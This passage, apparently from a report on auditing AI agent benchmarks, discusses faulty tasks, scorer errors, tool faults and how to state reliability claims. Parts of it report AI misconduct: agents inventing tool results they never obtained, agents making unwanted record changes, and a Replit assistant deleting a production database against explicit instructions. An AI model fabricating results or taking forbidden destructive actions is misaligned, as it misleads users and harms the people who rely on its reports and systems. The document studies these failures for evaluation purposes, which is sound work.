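| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

The overlap between the two human audits gives a rough estimate of the total number of faulty tasks. Cuadron's group flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 (80%) that Kirgis's group flagged. If Cuadron's group found 80% of all faulty tasks, and its 24 flags were all correct, the total is 24 / 0.8 = 30, one more than the 29 that the two groups flagged together. This estimate assumes that the faults one group missed were no harder than average for the other to find. Both groups probably missed some subtle faults, which would make 30 too low, while disputed flags would make it too high.

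The first model missed only two of the tasks that Kirgis's group flagged, and the second missed only one. This comparison favours the models, because the people checking by hand already had the models' results. The models also flagged about two thirds of the set, so reading only the flagged tasks would have saved little work.

Automatic audits are more useful for large collections. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 test sets. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of those that tested agents or tool use. These aren't reliable error rates. In three sets with known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings closely matched a known fault, and the agent missed 17% to 38% of the known faults. Some of the unmatched findings were real faults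 missing from the lists of known faults. The agent's findings are best used to decide which tasks people should read first.

### Run the same set-up again

A scorer that is right on average can still give different verdicts from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 passes, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

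We can compare this spread with chance. If each task had a 69.4% chance of success in every run, independent of the others, the standard deviation would be

```
√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points
```

The expected spread is 4.7 points if a weighted coin decides every task, and it should be smaller if some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The observed spread was 5.4 points. With only 23 runs, the excess over 4.7 could be chance, or it could come from something that affected many tasks in the same run, such as a service failure.

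The experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the scorer, because the agent acted differently each time and the judge model also wrote new marking criteria for every task in every run. A tester can save the trajectories from one run and score them repeatedly, so that any change in the verdicts must come from the judge. The tester can then hold the marking criteria fixed to find out whether the criteria or the final judgment causes the change.

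Averaging over more runs makes a score more stable, but only slowly. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, an average of five runs still has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Reruns also don't reveal consistent errors, such as a scorer that searches for "1628" and therefore rejects $708 every time.

### Test the tools themselves

Solvers and experts may both assume that a tool did what it reported. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption for 34 tools, drawn from four test sets, that are supposed to change something. They compared each tool's description with its code and, for three of the sets, with the state before and after a call. They confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a scorer.

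The most serious case was MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system. When an agent sends an order or a new measurement, the tool returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but it writes nothing to the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it. An agent careful enough to check the record would find the new entry missing and might send it again.

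The scorer uses the success message as evidence that the write happened, then checks the contents of the request. For 60 of the 150 tasks that involve a write, it looks only at the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads some records but never checks whether the new entry is there. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure how often agents sent a correctly filled request, not whether any agent changed a record.

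τ²-bench's telecom domain has a tool that sells extra data and, according to its description, requires an active phone line. Someone had disabled the code that checks for this, and the tool sold 40 gigabytes for a suspended line and billed the customer $80. No reference plan in the set uses the tool on an inactive line, so replaying the plans would not reveal the fault.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then built 1,120 trajectories in which the agent suspends a line, buys data for it and reactivates it. The scorer passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, which blocks the sale. This shows that the fault can reverse a verdict, but not that it has ever affected a real agent, because the researchers designed every trajectory to trigger it.

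The audit can't provide an error rate for the four sets either, because the group included several tools that it already knew or suspected were faulty. The audit's only complete count is for AgentDojo, a security test, where at least 5 of 25 tools that change something didn't match their descriptions. One marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in the listings, although the tool's description says the event will disappear.

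An automatic check that finds no faults is weak evidence that a tool works. When the group planted 51 faults in real tools, its checker caught 11. People reading the code had found seven of the eight confirmed faults.

### What τ-Bench Verified changed

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that a perfect agent could score at most about 70% on the original τ-bench's airline tasks and 92% on its retail tasks because of errors in the test set. They corrected the reference plans and added missing details to the instructions, which they considered incomplete for 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. One customer, for example, wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the scorer accepted only one.

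Some corrections fix original reference plans that exchanged a product for the identical product or charged for a bag that should have been free. Several others only allow independent steps, such as cancelling two orders, to be done in a different sequence, which a final-state check should have allowed already.

The table gives three models' scores before and after the corrections, averaged over three runs. The middle column divides the original score by the estimated limit. The result is what a model would score if it did as well on the repaired tasks as on those that were already possible to pass.

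| | Original | Original / limit | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 65% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 73% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 70% | 58.5% |
| **Retail** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 77.1% | 84% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 80% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 64.3% | 70% | 66.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. The three original scores were within 6 points of one another, too close to rank models on 50 tasks, while the corrected scores span 20 points. The faults had hidden most of the difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking. In retail, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also swapped ranks, but the corrected gap of 0.9 points is too small to matter.

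The estimated limits explain the retail scores to within about 3 points. They explain Claude's airline score equally well, but GPT-5 gained 14 points more than expected and Qwen gained 12 fewer. Much of this could be chance in such a small set. The clearer instructions may also have helped GPT-5 more than Qwen, in which case the corrected set tests a slightly different skill.

Faulty tasks can also be removed. On the *Benchmark* page of a site that tracks the reliability of agents, Princeton reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. It now leaves those tasks out of its main results. This avoids arguments about the right correction, but only 26 tasks remain, so the margin of error on a score of 70% grows from about 13 percentage points to 18. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page, the benchmark's maintainers added corrected tasks of their own in March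 2026 and marked the original collection as outdated.

### Faults in human-written and generated sets

Many of these faults have causes other than the use of models to write tasks. People wrote τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, including the ones with impossible dates and forbidden refunds. Experts wrote MCP-Atlas, where 13.5% of the audited verdicts were wrong. MedAgentBench's false success messages come from its tool's code, so they would mislead agents regardless of who wrote the tasks.

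Generated sets have plenty of faults too. TaskBench's sample had a 12% fault rate, and 17% of *τ-Emotion-Bench* tasks needed correction. Faults can be concentrated in the details, as in *ATBench* (2026), a set of generated agent trajectories with safety labels. After automatic filtering, reviewers changed the overall verdict of safe or unsafe for only 5 trajectories, but they made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm.

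We can't tell from these rates whether people or models make more mistakes. The reviewers applied different standards, and they differed in whether they counted faults before or after release and whether they counted wrong verdicts or faulty tasks. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers would need to check human-written and model-written tasks for the same tools, without knowing which were which.

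### A procedure for a new set

The checks below are ordered so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Running all of them requires working tools, so they can't all be applied to a set like TaskBench, whose everyday services exist only as descriptions.

1. **Check the tools.** Read the code of every tool that changes something. Call it with valid inputs and with inputs it should refuse, and compare the state before and after with the tool's description.
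2. **Run the reference plans through the scorer.** All of them should pass. Then drop a necessary call or change an amount in each plan, and make sure the altered version fails.
3. **Run trivial agents.** Include one that does nothing and one that prints everything it can read. If they pass a task, change the scorer or report that task separately.
4. **Run several capable agents from different companies.** Run each one several times and save the complete trajectories. If a model does the scoring, have it score the same trajectories repeatedly.
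5. **Investigate the odd results.** Experts should read the trajectories for tasks that no agent solved, that strong agents failed more often than weak ones, or that agents solved despite failing easier ones. A person should also attempt every unsolved task.
6. **Read a random sample of passes and failures.** The readers shouldn't see the scorer's verdicts. Only this sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, because the odd results contain more faults than usual. At the pace of Vaghasiya's experts, 100 trajectories would take about 18 hours of work.
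7. **Repair or remove the faulty tasks, then repeat the earlier checks on everything that changed.** Publish the corrections with a new version number, and rerun the old candidates before comparing them with new ones.

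## What does a score on such a set show about an agent's reliability?

If an agent writes an accepted plan for 90% of the 882 m&m's items, it can usually plan tasks of this kind. But fewer than 90% of its users might get what they asked for, because their requests may differ from the test items and a good plan can still fail when the tools run. A claim that the agent is reliable can mean at least five things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

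| Claim | Added evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent plans these items correctly | Correct labels, and a scorer that accepts every good plan |
| It plans similar items correctly | Enough independent items that the model didn't see in training |
| It succeeds every time on the same task | Repeated attempts at each task |
| It completes tasks with working tools | Live runs, with checks of the final state, side effects and answer |
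| It serves real users well | Tasks drawn from real use, and records of what happens after release |

### Wrong labels limit what a score can prove

Suppose 5% of the reference plans are wrong, so that an agent makes a mistake whenever it matches one of them. An agent that is right 99% of the time would score between 94% and 96%, but an agent that is right only 90% of the time could also score 95% if it matched every wrong plan. So no score on this test can show that an agent is 99% reliable. A score of 99% would show that it isn't, because the agent would have to match at least four fifths of the wrong plans and so could be right on at most 96% of the items.

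In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found faulty questions in older tests of skills such as mathematics, logic and reading. Leading models were then scoring about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and many people blamed the remaining errors on the labels. The group gave questions from 15 such sets to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K was faulty, and on most of the sets, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. But even after the group removed or corrected those questions, on most of the sets no model got everything right. For example, one question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

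Labels written by a program can also be wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, audited a set of simulated tool tasks and found that the tool calls stored as labels contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks (38%). In many cases, the software that generated the tasks had picked one random value, such as a product number, for the request and a different one for the label. Seven models averaged 27.5% when scored against the stored labels, and the same runs averaged 46.8% when scored against labels that Gurram rebuilt from the requests.

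Nobody knows how many wrong plans remained in m&m's after the review, so the highest reliability that a score could prove is also unknown. Tests that run the tools have the same limit, because their scorers also make mistakes.

### How far a score applies to similar items

We can treat the 882 items as a sample of everything the same procedure could have produced. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the 95% margin of error:

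```
margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)
       = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 882)
       = 0.020, or 2.0 points
```

This formula assumes that the items are independent, but the 882 requests come from only 317 tool graphs, an average of 2.78 requests per graph. An agent that can't connect the image classifier to the Wikipedia search will probably fail every request that needs that connection. If m is the average number of requests per graph and ρ is the correlation between results that share a graph, then

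```
adjusted margin = margin × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
                = 2.0 × √(1 + 1.78 × 0.5)
                = 2.7 points
```

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, probably a cautious one, since Miller's figures for three tests with grouped questions imply values from about 0.1 to 0.5. In the most extreme of those tests, which has about 16 questions per reading passage, the adjusted margin was three times the simple one. The effect on m&m's is smaller because its groups are smaller, although groups of unequal size would make it somewhat larger than this calculation suggests. Even the adjusted margin doesn't apply to new tools, since all 317 graphs use the same 33 tools.

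Very low failure rates are much harder to establish. A perfect score on 300 independent items is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99^300 = 0.049). After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes without a failure.

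Adding new tasks improves an estimate of an agent's average success more than repeating the same ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 attempts. If those attempts were all independent, the margin of error would be 0.9 points. The group treated each task as one unit and calculated a margin of 3.7 points. A single attempt per task would have given a margin of about 4.1 points, so the other 19 attempts did little to improve the estimate of average success, but they showed how consistent the agent was.

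#### Published items in training data

Ma's and Shen's groups both published their datasets, so models trained later may have seen the requests together with the reference plans. If a model has memorised a share of the items, its score is

```
score = memorised share
        + (1 − memorised share) × success on other items
```

A model that solves 80% of new items would score 85% if it had memorised a quarter of the test. Memorisation may also make the model look consistent, because it can recall the same answer on every attempt.

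To look for this effect, a team can use the same procedure to generate new items and keep them private. A lower score on the new items could mean that the model had seen the old ones or that the new ones are harder. To distinguish between these explanations, the team can also test a model trained before the old items appeared. If only the newer model scores lower on the new items, leakage is the likelier explanation. Small leaks would be hard to detect this way. With 882 old and 882 new items, a score near 90% and the correlation assumed above, the margin of error on the difference is almost 4 points.

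### Success on every attempt

An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

```
pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
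```

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

The same average success rate can produce very different values of pass^k:

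| How the agent performs | Average success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 41% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 56.5% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the easy half contributes 50 points and the other half contributes 6.5 (0.5 × 0.6^4). The simple calculation 0.8^4 gives 41%, which is correct only if every task is equally hard.

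The last column matters when the same task comes up repeatedly, as when many customers ask for the same kind of refund. Pass^k is easy to misapply to a user who makes four different requests. If those requests are drawn at random from the test, the chance that all four succeed is about 41% in every row.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

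Newer models are better, but their scores can still drop sharply when every repeated attempt must succeed. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% on a single attempt but 47.5% when it had to succeed on all 20. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Retrying would help if someone could recognise the successful attempt and undo the failed ones, but a failed attempt at a refund or a booking may already have changed something.

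Two models can have nearly the same average success rate and still differ in consistency. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of its attempts, close to Claude Opus 5's rate. We can use the published standard errors to estimate how much each model's success rate varied from task to task. By this estimate, Claude Opus 5 would succeed twice in a row on about 63% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on about 56%.

The best model can depend on the number of attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 9. But Claude earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude would therefore suit a user who can check several attempts and keep the best one, while GPT-6 Astra would suit someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

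#### Do more capable models behave more consistently?

The evidence is mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, giving them three attempts at each case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved on some attempts but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the stronger model's main advantage was consistency.

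In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their reliability score combines consistency with other qualities, such as how well an agent handles reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

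The way they measure consistency also explains some of the disagreement. If p is the success rate on a task, they score the consistency of its outcomes as

```
consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

On this consistency measure, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent, even though its pass^k rises. The measure is useful for studying predictability separately from ability, but a user choosing an agent usually needs both.

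Consistent steps across runs can be a sign of correct work. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of six models on 19 tasks. When a model chose similar tools in a similar order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when its choices varied more. Easy tasks may produce both consistent steps and correct answers, so this doesn't prove that making an agent more consistent would make it more accurate. An agent can also make the same mistake on every run.

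An overall pass^k can hide changes in individual tasks. If an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, the average may not change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs of the same tasks under both conditions to identify which ones became more or less reliable.

### Why longer plans score lower

The original GPT-4's TaskBench scores are now historical, but they help explain why accuracy falls as plans get longer. The table compares its exact matches of tools and links with what we would expect if it handled every tool in a long plan as well as it handled single-tool requests:

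| Tools in the plan | Items | Fully correct | Expected from the single-tool rate | Implied success per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,059 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 278 | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 1,313 | 60% | 89% | 85% |
| 5 | 731 | 42% | 82% | 84% |
| 8 | 60 | 25% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 64 | 31% | 68% | 89% |

The last column is the success rate per tool that would produce the observed score if the steps were independent. For plans with three or more tools, it stays between 84% and 89%. GPT-4's accuracy fell about as fast as we would expect if each tool in a longer plan had roughly a 15% chance of causing a mismatch, and it didn't collapse at a particular length. The higher score at ten tools may be due to chance, since the margin of error on 64 items is about 11 points.

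Planning several steps is probably harder than choosing one tool, because the agent also has to decide how many steps to use and how to connect them. But wrong labels and valid plans that differ from the reference could also lower scores on multi-step tasks. If each step of a reference plan has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 15% of eight-step plans contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^8).

In Shen and colleagues' sample, 12% of the plans had faults. If those faults were spread evenly over plans of average length, the rate would be about 3.5% per tool, and a quarter of the eight-tool labels would be wrong. An agent that handled each tool as well as it handles single-tool tasks would then score about 55% on eight-tool plans instead of 73%. GPT-4 scored 25%, so label errors at this rate can't explain the whole drop. They probably explain less than this calculation suggests, because some of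 the faults were in arguments, which this measure doesn't count.

Harmless differences in order don't explain much either. On the eight-tool items, Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose exactly the reference tools 35% of the time, so plans with the reference tools but different links account for only 10 of the 75 points it lost. Some of its other failed plans may have used a good substitute or left out an unnecessary step, and longer plans offer more opportunities for both. In m&m's, accepting substitutes added only 1.8 points to GPT-4's score, but the plans in that test set had at most three tools.

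Real planning difficulty therefore probably explains a large part of the decline, though we can't tell from these figures how much. Shen's group could find out by having people judge a sample of the rejected plans at each length.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found a decline on longer tasks. Across 23,392 runs of ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest group of tasks to 52.1% on the longest, and every model did worse. But the size of the drop depended on the type of work. Scores for extracting structured information barely changed with length, so the number of minutes or steps doesn't determine difficulty by itself.

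### How a wrong call affects the answer

Gurram measured how much damage a single mistake does by running the same tasks with and without a deliberate error. In the altered runs, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one important argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, a request for the weather in London might return the weather in Manchester. The agent could continue, notice the mismatch or make the call again.

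Gurram scored the runs with a program that checks the tools called, the arguments used, the resulting state and the values in the answer. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the deliberate error raised the failure rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some agents never made a valid call, so there was nothing to corrupt. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no invalid ones, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

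In that group, 277 tasks had succeeded without the deliberate error, and 186 of them (67%) failed with it. The other 91 still ended correctly, either because the agent repeated the call or because the altered call didn't affect the result. Most often, the agent in a failed task never repeated the call with the right value.

The experiment measures the effect of a wrong argument, but not how often agents make such mistakes on their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tools were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to newer agents. The estimated effect also depended heavily on the scoring method. The error raised the failure rate by an estimated 22 points when the program scored the pairs, but by 2.5 points when a panel of three language models scored the same pairs. The panel was given only a description of each task, not the correct values.

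#### Answers without tool calls

An agent can also report a tool's result without having used the tool. Gurram found such fabricated results in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are minimum estimates, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a judge model identified.

When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the software running the agent accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model obtained no tool result. Another interface might prevent many of these cases, so the rates measure a model and its software together.

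In a smaller experiment, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. Simulated tools therefore don't seem to be the main cause of fabrication, although one model, GPT-4.1, fabricated less often with real tools.

A plan-matching test can't detect this failure, because an agent could write the correct kimono plan, run neither tool and invent the answer, and its plan would still get full marks. Robustness tests can miss it too. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected by the errors Gurram deliberately introduced because it ran no tools in 165 of its 175 altered runs.

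### Recovery and harmful side effects

Li and colleagues classified the failed attempts on their business tasks and found that, on average, about 80% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 96%. Software gave each failure only one label, based on what appeared in the trajectory, so the labels don't necessarily identify the original cause.

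Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well when tools failed at random, perhaps because a call that times out may work on the second try. An agent that can't cancel an order because it has already shipped needs a different plan, so a reliability test should include both kinds of failure.

Failures also vary in how much harm they do. An agent that gives up may cost the user some time, while one that refunds the wrong customer leaves a problem for somebody to fix. Li and colleagues' checks fail an attempt if it makes any unwanted change, even when it also completes the task. We can multiply each model's failure rate by the share of failures classified as wrong updates:

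| Model | Failed attempts | Failures classified as wrong updates | Wrong updates among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 failed almost equally often, but GPT-5.4 made about four times as many wrong updates. The true rate of wrong updates may be higher for every model, because an attempt labelled as a tool error could also have changed the wrong record.

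Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A plan-matching score gives no estimate of how often such failures will happen. To estimate that, testers have to run the agent in an environment where it can do damage, check for unwanted changes and count serious failures separately. At 10,000 requests a day, even a 0.1% rate of harmful actions would mean about ten a day.

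How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, yet be unacceptable if it acts alone. Before letting an agent act alone, a company could have it propose actions on real requests while staff decide which to carry out. This would test the agent on the company's own mix of tasks and on the way its customers phrase them. Phrasing matters because Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction still affected many models' success.

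### How to word the result

For the imagined agent that scored 90% on m&m's, the evidence would support this claim:

In one run, the agent wrote an accepted plan for 794 of 882 m&m's items (90%). The 95% margin of error for new items made in the same way is about 3 percentage points, allowing for requests that share a tool graph. We did not run the plans or repeat the test, and we do not know how many reference plans are wrong.

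It would not support this one:

> The agent completes users' tasks with 90% reliability.

The second claim treats accepted plans as completed tasks and test items as users' requests. It also implies that the agent would solve the same tasks again. A larger set of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't fix any of these problems. If the agent used GPT-4, the report should also mention that GPT-4 wrote the requests, since that may have raised the agent's score.

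Li and colleagues' live runs support a stronger statement:

Claude Opus 5 attempted each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. It passed every check in 66.5% of attempts (95% margin of error 3.7 points) and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks.

The tasks used synthetic records and simulated users who cooperated and never changed their goals, so Claude Opus 5's score does not show that it would complete two thirds of a company's customer requests.
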